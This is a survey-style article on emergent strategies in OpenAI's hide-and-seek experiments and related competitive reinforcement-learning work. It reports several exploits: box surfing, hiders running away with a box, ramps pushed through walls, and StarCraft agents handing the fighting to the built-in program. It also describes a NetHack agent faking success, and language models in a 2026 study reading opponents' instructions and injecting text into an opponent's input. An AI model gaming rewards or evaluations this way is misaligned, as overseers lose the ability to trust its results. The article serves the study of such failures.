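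Some smaller design choices also greatly changed how much training the agents needed. Baker and colleagues mention the minimum number of elongated boxes (three in the main game) and whether locks belong to a team or to an individual agent. Giving each agent its own locks could make training take far longer.

Agents trained on varied games coped with somewhat larger ones. Baker and colleagues tested them, without further training, with four to six hiders and with three or four ramps. The hiders' reward fell only gradually, although more hiders are harder to conceal and more ramps take longer to secure. So the hiders had learned something more flexible than a fixed routine for two ramps.

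To see what competition contributed, Baker and colleagues trained other agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely been in before, a method called *count-based exploration*. When a situation was defined only by where the boxes were, a lone agent moved boxes a lot. When it included everything that hide-and-seek agents can observe, the agents moved boxes much less, presumably because almost any change then counted as new. OpenAI describes the movement as seemingly undirected, with nothing like shelter construction. This shows that rewarding novelty is a poor substitute for hide-and-seek's reward in this simulator, but not that tool use requires an opponent that is also learning, because the comparison removed the goal of hiding and seeking along with the competition.

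### Changing the rules

Baker and colleagues also tested a version in which hiders could earn extra reward from five food pellets near the centre, but only while every hider was out of sight. The agents went through the same first four stages, but the hiders now built their forts around the food.

A harder version had a single pellet that disappeared when a hider ate it and reappeared elsewhere in a central square. To keep eating safely, the hiders needed a fort large enough to enclose the whole square. They learned to build one, but the amount of training depended heavily on the size of the square:

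- With sides one sixth as long as the play area's, it took 15 billion steps.
- With sides one fifth as long, it took 45 billion.
- With sides one quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

The square's area grew from about 3% of the floor to 4% and then 6%. Perhaps a small fort was already good enough in the last case. It protects the hiders immediately, while a large fort brings more food only once it is nearly complete, so the hiders get little reward to learn from while building it.

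The most surprising result came from the food protection game, in which being seen no longer mattered. The area held 50 food pellets, spread over a central square covering 44% of the floor. Two seekers earned reward by collecting food, and three hiders lost as much as the seekers gained. Only the hiders could move during the first 100 of the 200 steps, and they had to stand still for the last 60. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to use their seven elongated boxes to wall off as much of the food as possible.

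After about 70 billion steps of training, the hiders learned to imprison the seekers. Two hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner while the third followed at a distance. Once they had finished, the third quickly fetched a box for the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. The hiders used a double layer of boxes to stop the seekers from escaping.

In hindsight, confining the seekers to a cell is a better plan than the one the researchers had in mind. A cell for two players needs far fewer boxes than a wall around 44% of the floor, and it keeps working after the hiders have to stop moving. It also doesn't rely on a flaw in the physics. The seekers could not move themselves during the preparation phase, but the rules did not prevent other players from moving them.

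The details of the trap depended on a small penalty that kept hiders away from the outer walls after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, the strategy took half as much training to appear, and one hider stayed in the cell with the trapped seekers. With the penalty applied throughout, it took twice as long, and the hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box. The same plan appeared in all three versions, which suggests it was not a fluke of one penalty setting. Food protection is therefore also a good reason to doubt predictions about what a set of rules will produce, since the people who wrote these rules predicted the wrong outcome.

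### Replications and cheaper training

OpenAI released the code for building these games and some trained policies, and later archived the code. The instructions explain how to create a game and watch a saved policy play it, but not how to train a policy. In May 2024, a user asked on OpenAI's page for the code whether anyone could reproduce the training. Studies that have tried something similar have mostly used simpler games.

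Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) came closest to a reproduction in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*. They start many practice games in the middle. They explain why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 earns a point only by winning n rounds in a row. Against a player choosing at random, that happens with probability 1/3ⁿ, or about once in 59,000 games for n = 10. The number of games needed therefore grows exponentially with n in ordinary training, but only in proportion to n if training can start from the last round and work backwards.

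In hide-and-seek nobody can list the rounds in advance, so the algorithm saves situations that come up during play. It starts 70% of practice games from saved situations and prefers those with a high weight:

w(s) = α · (average change in estimated value)² + (variance of the estimates)

The first term is large where the agents' estimates of a situation s have been changing quickly, and the second is large where different estimates disagree. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. During the fort-building stage, the algorithm chose many starts with the hiders already inside the room. During the ramp-use stage, it favoured starts with the seeker close to the room's walls.

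With this method, agents in a small quadrant game went through running, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed. The hiders' average reward per game started at about −20 and rose to 30 with forts. It fell only to 25 when the seeker learned to use the ramp, then rose to about 40. Ramp use was a visible advance, but the seeker still lost most of the time.

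This was a much easier game than OpenAI's main one. It had two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp, lasted 80 steps, and let every agent see everything. So the halving is a fair comparison between two ways of training on the same game, but it doesn't directly measure how much training it takes to reach all six stages.

An earlier study set a simpler task and is more informative about why ramp use is hard. In *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a seeker on a single desktop machine to use a ramp to enter a closed room. The hider followed a fixed policy. Training began with easy cases, in which the ramp was already next to the wall and the seeker next to the ramp, then expanded to harder ones. The trained seeker succeeded more than 90% of the time.

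Agents can learn to use ramps without an arms race if someone sets up the closed room and knows which cases are easy. In OpenAI's study, the hiders built the closed room, and the seekers had to bring a ramp to the wall by chance. Competition created the problem without anyone deciding that the agents should learn to use ramps.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, tried a version with flying agents. They left out ramps, which flying seekers don't need to get over walls, and gave the building doors and windows that hiders could block. Their agents learned to run, chase and build shelters. Kamal and colleagues count seekers flying through windows as satisfying the ramp-use stage, although this involves no tool.

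Kamal and colleagues report that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in OpenAI's study. But OpenAI's figure counts games, and comes to about 6 billion steps. Measured in steps, the difference looks even larger, but the agents were solving different problems. Kamal and colleagues rewarded hiders directly for closing a door or window, so the shelters were not an emergent strategy. They also raised the difficulty through four prepared levels. In a comparison run of 3.3 million steps without the levels, the hiders learned only to run away.

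Another way to save time is to speed up the simulator without changing the learning. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) present Madrona, a game engine that runs thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. Their version of hide-and-seek reached 1.9 million steps per second on a single consumer graphics card, about 270 times the speed of OpenAI's released simulator on a desktop processor. OpenAI's large distributed system averaged about 260,000 steps per second while training agents to the point of ramp defence, but that figure includes the time spent on learning.

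Shacklett and colleagues estimate that the whole progression would take about a day and a half on one such card. They put it at 115 billion steps and count seven stages instead of six. They also expect forts and ramp use to emerge in under four hours, but that figure seems to leave out the time spent on learning. OpenAI's agents began to use ramps after roughly 100 million games, or 24 billion steps, which would take three and a half hours to simulate at Madrona's top speed. Simulation took up only 54% of the running time in preliminary training tests, so reaching ramp use would take about six and a half hours with learning included.

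Even so, this would let a single desktop machine run an experiment that once required a large computing cluster. But these are projections from the simulator's speed, and Shacklett and colleagues do not report any agents that went through the stages. A new run might also end differently. Madrona's hide-and-seek uses its own basic physics library, while OpenAI's used the more advanced simulator MuJoCo, according to the questions page on Madrona's website. Agents should still learn to build forts and use ramps, but they may not learn box surfing, which depends on exactly how a box moves when the agent on top of it pushes.

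In *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), agents based on a pretrained model played a one-against-one version of hide-and-seek. They built shelters by the fourth round of five games and used ramps by the tenth, but the pretrained model already contained knowledge of what ramps and walls are for.

### How far the progression could go

Baker and colleagues suggest that self-play with simple rules could lead to "open-ended growth in complexity" if the environment is complex enough, but they do not expect their own game to produce more than six strategies. The two claims are compatible, but the experiment is evidence mainly for the one about their own game.

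Each defence deprives the seekers of something they could use. Forts block their view, ramp defence leaves them no movable ramps, and surf defence leaves them no movable boxes. After that, the seekers can win only if the hiders run out of time or leave a gap. In the smaller quadrant game of 2023, where the hiders can secure the only ramp, Chen and colleagues treat ramp defence as a Nash equilibrium and stop there. A seventh stage would therefore probably need another kind of object or another action, which a person would have to add.

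None of the food games produced a longer chain of strategies than the original game. They did change where the hiders built and whom they walled in, which supports the claim that competition leads to tool use under a range of rules.

Baker and colleagues believe that six stages is the limit, but they had also wrongly expected the progression to end at stage four. Box surfing emerged about 270 million games after ramp defence, more than twice as many games as all the earlier stages took combined. Anyone who stopped training at 300 million games would have concluded that the agents had finished developing new strategies. The belief about six is better founded, because the seekers now have so little left to use, but a long period without new strategies is weak evidence on its own.

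The main training curves come from three runs with different random seeds, which give only a rough idea of how reliably training reaches the sixth stage. If only 37% of runs reached it, all three would still do so about one time in twenty. The sixth stage also appeared with one player per team, with seven boxes of fixed shapes, and with separate parameters for each agent, so it did not depend on one particular set-up. But all of these versions used OpenAI's own simulator and training system. Other groups have since obtained forts and ramp use in simpler games, and one of them also obtained ramp defence. None of the later studies described here reports box surfing or the defence against it.

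## Strategies that exploit the simulator

Box surfing is an *exploit*, a strategy that works only because of a flaw or omission in the simulator or the rules. It depends on an oversight in OpenAI's simulator. The agents found at least three other exploits that are not among the six published stages. OpenAI described all four as surprising behaviours when it announced the study, and the technology news site Packt Hub listed them in its report. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account, as one of 26 cases in which AI systems found solutions that surprised their developers.

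### Running away for ever

Early versions of the play area had no outer boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it, away from the seekers, until the game ended. Agents can grab only what is in front of them, so running backwards kept the wall between the hider and the seekers. The hiders also had a head start from the preparation phase, and without a boundary they never had to stop or turn round.

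Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way. Packt Hub, however, reports that hiders learned the trick only "in rare cases" and that the object they carried was a box. Both accounts could be right if the hiders discovered the trick in only a few training runs but became unbeatable in those. The "wall" was probably one of the elongated boxes, since walls in the published game do not move.

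OpenAI's researchers put walls around the play area and added a penalty for going too far outside it. Dharna and colleagues presume that the penalty was a backup in case agents got past the walls. If an agent loses c points for each step outside, a hider there scores at most 1 − c per step, while a hider inside scores at least −1. Running away is therefore always worse than staying inside if c is greater than 2, and the published penalty is 10.

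After these changes, the hiders began using the boxes and ramps inside the arena to build shelters. In some of the later games without inner walls, hiders still carried a box as a shield, but in a limited space a seeker at least has a chance of getting round it.

### Surfing boxes and removing ramps

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, a seeker on top of a box can grab the box and push itself forward, taking the box along. This works because the simulator applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground, and applies no equal force in the opposite direction to anything else. A person standing on a loose crate could not cross a room by pulling on it, except perhaps in small jerks. Trying to walk would not work either, because the person's feet would push the crate backwards instead of pushing against the ground.

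Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* points out that box surfing gives the seeker both height and mobility. The seeker can ride around the arena looking over walls, whereas a ramp gets it over a wall only where the ramp stands.

OpenAI could have prevented surfing by letting agents push themselves only while they touched the floor. The published experiments left the physics unchanged, and the hiders learned to prevent surfing by locking every box. According to Quanta Magazine, they had learned this by 458 million games, roughly 70 million after surfing appeared.

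Hiders also exploited how the simulator handles contact between objects. They could force a ramp through the wall and out of the seekers' reach by pushing it into a corner of the play area at just the right angle. Physics simulators often let objects overlap slightly and then push them apart, so a hard push into a corner can presumably drive a ramp far enough into the wall that it comes out the other side.

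Removing a ramp helps the hiders more than locking it. Seekers can still climb a locked ramp, and they need one to start box surfing because the boxes are too high to climb onto directly. If hiders had been able to remove both ramps in every game, box surfing would probably never have emerged. In the published results the hiders lock the ramps, so either OpenAI corrected the flaw or the hiders could not find the angle needed to remove them reliably enough. Dharna and colleagues do not mention a specific fix.

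Seekers also launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to an OpenAI Twitter post quoted by The Sociable, a technology site. The post doesn't include a cause or a fix. The angle mattered, which suggests another fault in the contact physics, perhaps one that pushes overlapping objects apart too strongly.

Hiders could counter box surfing with a lock action they already had. But seekers had no counter to hiders that could run forever, and would have had none if they had lost both ramps. An exploit without a counter-strategy can end an autocurriculum, and the designers then have to step in if they want new strategies to keep appearing.

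### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues treat all of these cases as *reward hacking*, which means obtaining reward in an effective but unintended way. They divide it into two overlapping categories, flawed rewards and flawed environments. A flawed reward lets an agent score well within the rules without doing what the designers wanted, and designers usually fix it by changing what earns points. In a flawed environment, the reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or a missing constraint lets the agent bypass the challenge. Designers usually fix this by changing the simulator.

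In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, a separate learning agent controls each unit in the team. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, but some shields regenerate. The agents learned to let these enemies live, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again. The game worked as intended, but rewarding damage did not reliably encourage the agents to win.

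In experiments without such intermediate rewards, the agents exploited a flaw in the environment. When they left the area in which they controlled their units, StarCraft's built-in program, a fairly competent player, took over the fighting. The researchers stopped this by changing what happened at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues say that if the researchers had instead penalised agents for handing over control, the case would belong with the cases of flawed rewards.

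If exploits are classified by what was changed to fix them, running away for ever is both a reward flaw and an environment flaw, because OpenAI changed both. Dharna and colleagues list it as an environment flaw for this reason, but concede that it could easily have gone in the other group. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), a study of how agents exploit badly designed rewards, lists the same behaviour as reward hacking and mentions only the missing penalty.

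What an agent learns depends on both what earns reward and what is possible, so designers can often block the same behaviour by changing either one. This is why the nature of a flaw can seem to depend on how someone later repaired it. The hiders did not need a mistake in the physics to run away, since a child with a head start and a sheet of plywood could do much the same in a large enough field. OpenAI had left out a rule that human players take for granted, and could add it either as a penalty that made running away unrewarding or as a wall that made it impossible.

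Box surfing more clearly results from a flaw in the environment. The designers wanted seekers to find hiders, and surfing seekers did. A penalty for surfing might also have stopped it, but the designers would have had to define surfing precisely enough for a program to detect it, and agents could still have used the faulty force in other ways.

### The status of box surfing

Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of six emergent strategies in the results section of their paper, but in the discussion they list it among the inaccuracies in the environment that agents exploited.

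There is a good case for counting box surfing as a strategy. The rules let agents climb on boxes and grab them, and according to Quanta Magazine, nothing prohibited doing both at once. Surfing also takes several steps in the right order. Most importantly, it forced the hiders to find a new defence. The learning algorithm also does not distinguish the simulator's faulty force from intended features such as the ramps.

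Thor Benson (2019) quotes lead researcher Bowen Baker in Inverse as saying that box surfing probably surprised the team most. Baker also told Quanta Magazine that it was exciting to see. In Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*, he takes the agents' use of glitches as a sign that AI might solve problems that people do not yet know how to solve. The glitches show how thoroughly training can search for a solution, but they are weaker evidence about real problems because each of these solutions depends on the simulated world differing from the real one.

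The argument against counting box surfing is that it would not work with real boxes. OpenAI presented the study as evidence that competition can lead to "physically grounded and human-relevant behavior", but nobody can learn how to move a real box from box surfing. Dharna and colleagues write that the designers wanted creative strategies like those a human player might try, without exploiting flaws in the physics. In a real arena, a seeker could still bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and look over a nearby wall, but it could not then ride the box to the next wall.

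An emergent strategy can also be an exploit. Box surfing is good evidence that competition can keep producing new problems for the players, but not that the players learn skills that would work elsewhere.

### Counting strategies and interpreting win rates

The number of strategies depends on whether exploits are counted. OpenAI's total of six includes box surfing, and leaving it out gives five. The hiders respond to surfing by locking every box, which would work in real physics but has little purpose if nobody can surf. Leaving out both gives four. Adding three other exploits to the original six (running away with a shield, removing ramps and launching from ramps) gives nine.

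Stage totals from different studies are hard to compare because some stages exploit the simulator. *SRL* (2023), which presents a system for training agents on more than ten thousand processor cores, lists four stages for OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, ending with the hiders locking the ramps. The two missing stages are box surfing and the defence against it, so the total alone does not show that these agents learned fewer legitimate skills than OpenAI's. Surfing may not have appeared, or training may have ended too early.

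Exploits may not show up in win rates or rewards. Hiders can earn the full 144 points by locking both ramps or by pushing them through a wall. In the StarCraft experiments, the researchers saw the reward rising and thought the agents were learning to fight. They didn't discover that StarCraft's own program was doing the fighting until they looked at the agents' behaviour.

A more capable learner may find exploits that earlier ones missed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that played NetHack, a dungeon exploration game, and had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent was credited with success in 40% of attempts, an unprecedented rate, but it was staying on the first level. There it ate a mould that causes hallucinations and waited for a nearby monster to take on the Oracle's appearance, which the reward program counted as reaching the Oracle. Earlier algorithms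 had not found this exploit, so the absence of exploits in their play did not show that the game had none.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language model evaluation, recommends that reports on such behaviour state the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, the number of independent runs, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is removed. To apply this to box surfing, researchers could change the simulator so that agents can push themselves only while touching the floor or a ramp, then replay the trained seekers against the same hiders. Any fall in the seekers' reward would roughly measure how much they had relied on the flaw, though it might overstate this if the change also disturbed ordinary movements, such as jumping from a ramp into a fort. Further training in the corrected simulator would show whether the seekers can find another way past locked ramps.

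Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, build the distinction into the test itself. They gave language models text-based games and access to a simulated file system, in which they had planted opportunities to cheat that a program can detect automatically. In the two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's instructions, and another lets a player insert text into what the opponent reads. Roth and colleagues then report two figures:

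- The *hack rate* is the share of runs in which a model uses a planted opportunity at least once. In the main comparison, each run consists of three games.
- The *hack-free win rate* is the share of games won among those in which the model does not cheat.

GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs and won 43% of its hack-free games. GPT-5.4-mini never read its opponent's instructions and won 56% of its hack-free games. A single overall win rate would have mixed honest and dishonest games for GLM-5.1, but not for GPT-5.4-mini.

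The hack-free win rate is still an imperfect measure of skill. In the single-player puzzles, most models cheated more often as the puzzles got harder, so the games without cheating may be easier than average. The method also detects only exploits of flaws researchers have planted. It would not have detected box surfing, because OpenAI's researchers did not know surfing was possible until their agents did it.

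## Strategies reported in other physical and visual contests

The forts, ramps and box surfing all come from versions of one game with movable boxes. Other researchers have trained agents to wrestle, play soccer, capture flags and hide objects, and their results can be used to check whether findings hold outside that game. Recognisable strategies appeared in all of these contests, but every study relied on something besides a learning opponent and a reward for winning.

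### Wrestling and penalty kicks

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) describes four one-against-one contests that use two kinds of simulated body, a four-legged "ant" with eight powered joints and a humanoid with 17. In sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a round ring. In Kick and Defend, one agent tries to kick a ball into a goal that the other guards. The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser loses 1,000. Both agents lose 1,000 points if a sumo match is drawn, so a draw is no better than a loss.

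A reward at the end of the match is little help to a humanoid that cannot yet stand. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a reward for basic movement and gradually replaced it with the result:

rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)Rₜ

Here sₜ is the movement reward at step t, and Rₜ is the result of the match, which is 0 until the last step. The weight αₜ falls to 0 over roughly the first 10–15% of training. In sumo, the movement reward favoured standing up and staying near the centre of the ring. Once αₜ reached 0, only the result counted, except in Kick and Defend, where a successful defender always earned 500 extra points for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end.

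The humanoid wrestlers learned a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In a different run, one wrestler charged and the other stepped out of the way at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right before shooting, which Bansal and colleagues interpret as an attempt to fool the defender. In a game where one humanoid had to block another's path, the blocker learned to raise its hand and the runner eventually learned to duck.

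The evidence for these strategies is mostly video. Different random seeds often led to different behaviour, and there are no counts of how often each strategy appeared.

There is better evidence about the movement reward, which agents needed at the start of training but which held them back if it stayed. Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept the reward throughout, and these lost by a clear margin to agents for which it had faded out. The wrestlers that kept it just stood up and moved to the centre, and the kickers that kept it carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

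Learning to wrestle also helped an agent stay upright without an opponent. When Bansal and colleagues exposed a trained wrestler to simulated wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 of a possible 500 steps, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. In the strongest wind, the figures were 123 and 95. Wrestling is good practice for resisting pushes, but the experiment does not show whether training against random pushes would have worked as well.

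### Teamwork in soccer and Capture the Flag

Liu, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind studied two-against-two soccer in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019). Each player had a much simpler body, a sphere with two fixed arms, and could accelerate, turn and jump. A match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

Each training match used four agents drawn at random from a population of 32, so every agent had many different teammates and opponents. An agent whose expected win rate against another fell below 47% could copy the stronger agent's network and training settings, with some random changes to the settings. This method, *population-based training*, combines reinforcement learning with a kind of evolution.

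The agents earned reward for scoring and lost it for conceding. They also earned smaller rewards for running towards the ball and for moving it towards the opponents' goal. Passing earned no reward of its own. The evolutionary process adjusted the weight of each reward and soon reduced the relative weight of running towards the ball. The penalty for conceding shrank almost to nothing, then grew again late in training, so the agents learned to score before they learned to defend.

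The players first moved at random, then all chased the ball, and later spread out and passed. The total number of passes stayed about the same during training, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, while interceptions over the same distance did not. If the players had only learned to kick harder, long interceptions should have increased as well.

Liu and colleagues also tested passing directly. They gave an agent the ball, put two opponents in front of it, and placed a teammate on its left or right. After 5 billion steps of training, the agent dribbled regardless of where its teammate was. After 80 billion steps, it tried to pass, and its actions depended on the teammate's position. In one example, the teammate passed the ball back. This test is stronger evidence of coordination than a highlight video because the researchers controlled where the teammate stood.

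Capture the Flag requires longer plans. A player scores by carrying the flag from the opponents' base to its team's base, but only while the team's own flag is safe there. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and returns to its base. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained on a version of this game built from the video game Quake III Arena. The agents played five-minute matches in teams of two, on a new random map each time, and saw only a small first-person image.

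A baseline agent rewarded only for the match result learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues instead used the game's points for 13 kinds of event, such as capturing a flag. Each of the 30 agents had its own weights for these events. Reinforcement learning increased an agent's weighted points, while an evolutionary process replaced agents that lost too often with altered copies of better ones, so the weights could change in whatever way helped the agents win.

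To find strategies, the researchers cut matches into two-second segments and had a program group similar segments into 32 clusters. The clusters included defending the home base, following a teammate, and waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. This method shows how common each behaviour was at each point in training, which a video does not. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.

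Agents defended their home base more often towards the end of training, as their evolved penalty for an opposing capture increased. Some changes in strategy may therefore have come from the changing rewards as much as from the opponents' play. Only agents whose networks had memory working at two different speeds learned to wait in the opponents' base.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared the agents with 40 people with experience in first-person games. On maps that were new to both, a team of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per match than a team of two people. The agents had faster reactions and hit 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people. But when the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a similar level, the agents still won more often than people, so aim does not fully explain the difference.

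### Hiding from camera images

*Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019) gave its hider only a first-person image of a square arena with obstacles, whereas OpenAI's hiders received exact positions as numbers. The hider earned 0.001 for each step it survived and lost 1 if the seeker touched it. Only the hider learned, using the same PPO algorithm as OpenAI's agents. The seeker followed a fixed program that chased the hider when it was visible, went to its last known position after losing sight of it, and then patrolled a set route.

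To compare strategies, Chen and colleagues recorded whether the hider could see the seeker, whether the seeker could see the hider, and whether the hider could see an obstacle. These three conditions, which are much like XLand's predicates, give eight possible combinations. The researchers counted how often each combination occurred over 50,000 steps and subtracted its frequency for an untrained hider.

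The standard hider mostly turned its back on the seeker and ran. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the two players having similar speeds, although they list the hider's speed as 2 units per second and the seeker's as 1.5. A slower hider spent more time out of sight with an obstacle in view, which they interpret as using the surroundings to make up for being slow. A fast hider with an extra reward for staying unseen learned to watch the seeker from behind.

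The slower hider's strategy barely worked. The hider survived an average of 73 steps, compared with 46 for an untrained hider of the same speed. It lasted all 1,000 steps in only about 1% of games, while the standard hider did so in 45%. Counting visible states can show that an agent has a habit, but not whether the habit is effective.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that a moderate disadvantage makes an agent learn more about its surroundings. They tested this by predicting, from activity inside the hider's network, whether the seeker could see the hider. The predictions were about 95% accurate in three versions of the game, compared with 75% in the standard version. But the hider was no slower in those three versions than in the standard one. Two of them had a less predictable seeker, and the third rewarded the hider for staying out of sight. The results could equally mean that agents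 learn about visibility when the game or the reward makes them track it.

In *Cache*, a hider conceals an object instead of itself and wins if the seeker cannot find it. Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues trained a hider and a seeker to play the game in realistic simulated kitchens and living rooms (*Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, 2019).

The researchers divided the game into five stages: exploring the room, choosing an area, choosing an exact spot, putting the object there, and seeking. Each stage had its own actions and rewards. When choosing an area, the hider simulated a seeker searching its internal map and favoured places where the search took longer. The hider considered the seeker's point of view because it was designed to, so this behaviour did not emerge from play.

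The hiders learned where to put things, as seekers found objects less often when the hider came from later in training. Human seekers found 77% of the objects that the trained hider concealed in its training rooms, and 80% of those that other people concealed there. They found 90% of the trained hider's objects in rooms where it had not trained, so part of its skill was probably knowledge of particular rooms.

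### What the agents needed besides competition

| Game | Who learned | Reward besides the result | Opponents in training | Variety of layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo, Kick and Defend | both sides | basic movement, mostly early on | old versions | starting conditions vary more over time |
| Soccer | all four players | running to the ball, moving it forward | population of 32 | pitch size varies |
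| Capture the Flag | all four players | points for 13 kinds of event | population of 30 | new map every match |
| Visual Hide and Seek | hider only | surviving each step, sometimes being unseen | fixed program | one map in most versions |
| Cache | both sides | separate rewards for each stage | learning opponent | many different rooms |

Help early in training mattered most where agents were unlikely to win by chance. A humanoid that falls over will almost never score a goal, and an agent moving at random will almost never bring a flag home. OpenAI's hide-and-seek avoids this problem because even untrained seekers sometimes see a hider, and both teams receive a reward at every step after the preparation phase. Its success without extra rewards may therefore depend on the game being easy to start learning.

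In the sumo, soccer and Capture the Flag studies, the most useful rewards also changed during training. Bansal and colleagues removed the movement reward on a fixed schedule, while in the other two studies evolution changed the reward weights. In Jaderberg and colleagues' Capture the Flag experiment, the weight on picking up the opponents' flag started large and then fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent roughly doubled.

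The sumo strategies appeared when an agent played against its own past versions, so a large population was not essential. Bansal and colleagues also trained three policies together, each playing against the others, and compared the best of them with the best of three policies trained separately. Training together clearly helped the humanoid but made little difference to the ant.

In Kick and Defend, kickers did not learn to kick if the positions of the ball and the players varied a lot from the start of training. With no variation, they learned to kick from only one ball position. Bansal and colleagues solved both problems by starting with little variation and gradually adding more. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents coped with random walls from the start, but they did not also have to learn to stand up.

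### Cycles, forgetting and fixed habits

When Bansal and colleagues trained each agent only against its latest opponent, one side often got ahead early and the other never recovered. During very long training, agents also overspecialised against their opponent, and win rates swung back and forth as each adapted to the other.

The remedy was to choose opponents at random from between version δv and version v, where v is the latest. With δ = 1 the agent meets only the latest version, and with δ = 0 it meets the whole history. Four humanoid wrestlers, trained with different values of δ, then played one another:

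| δ | Opponents in training | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | latest only | 25% | 53% |
| 0.8 | most recent fifth | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | most recent half | 63% | 17% |
| 0 | whole history | 35% | 54% |

Drawing opponents from the whole history worked poorly for humanoids, probably because the earliest ones fall over by themselves and their opponents learn nothing from them. Even untrained ants stay on their feet, and ants did best when trained against the whole history, winning 50% of games compared with 34–36% for the other settings.

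This result does not hold for every sumo simulator. In the RoboSumo experiments in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), agents trained against the latest, the best or a random past opponent were almost equally good, with win rates between 49% and 51% against each other.

Soccer shows signs of a rock-paper-scissors pattern. Liu and colleagues compared ten teams trained with different methods and found three in which team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B 71.1% against C, and C 65.3% against A. Because draws count for both sides, these percentages alone do not prove that each team beats the next. The pattern suggests that no single style of play is best, but because the teams came from separate training runs, it is not an example of one group of learners returning to its old strategies.

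Weihs and colleagues noticed a small case of forgetting in Cache. A seeker trained for a million games was very slightly worse than an untrained one at finding objects left close to where the hider started. They attribute this to the seeker having learned not to expect such a poor hiding place.

People could exploit the Capture the Flag agents' habits. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map. After six hours of practice, the testers could win consistently by mapping the agents' preferred routes and talking to each other to coordinate captures that avoided them. When the map changed every match, they won only 25% of matches and drew 6.3%. The agents were no longer learning, so they could not adapt to the new tactic as they might have during training.

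### Contests with real robots

Robots can now perform many of the physical skills that these simulations studied. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes an earlier milestone in which reinforcement learning produced whole sequences of soccer behaviour, but the robot needed a laboratory motion-capture system to track positions. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) presents SoccerBot, a single policy that lets a Unitree G1 humanoid robot move, trap the ball, dribble and kick.

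SoccerBot learned its style of movement from recordings of human players, and it switches between skills on command. This is a considerable advance in athletic ability, but it is not evidence of emergent strategy because people supplied both the movements and the list of skills.

Table tennis is closer to the original sumo research. *From Hitter to Player* (2026), which cites Bansal and colleagues, separates strategy from body control in competitive play between humanoids. This is another way to avoid making an agent learn to move and compete at the same time. The paper also cites work in *Nature* by Dürr and colleagues, in which an autonomous robot outplayed elite human players.

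*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots with forward-facing cameras, in which a person drives the hider. The seeker provokes the hider into revealing where it is going. It briefly shows itself, which makes the hider take evasive action, then moves out of view and watches the hider return to its original route.

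This works best at what Ghose and colleagues call a *critical decision point*, a place where the hider's possible plans lead to different next moves. Suppose the hider has eight plans that the seeker considers equally likely. In a corridor where all eight go straight ahead, watching the next move reveals nothing. At a junction where four turn left and four turn right, a single glimpse rules out half of them. For each place s, the researchers add up the disagreement between every pair of plans:

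M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ)

Here πᵢ gives the probability of each next move under plan i, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A place counts as a critical decision point if its total is high enough. The seeker looks up to five moves ahead and prefers actions that should bring it closer to the hider and bring the hider closer to such a point. Each time it sees the hider move, it updates the probability of each plan.

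In tests with real robots, a seeker using the new method caught the hider in an average of 27 time steps. A seeker that explored at random took 39 steps longer, and one that tried to get close took 24 steps longer. Closing in directly worked badly because the hider kept seeing the seeker and evading it, which hid the hider's real plan. The new method was also fastest in all four simulated environments.

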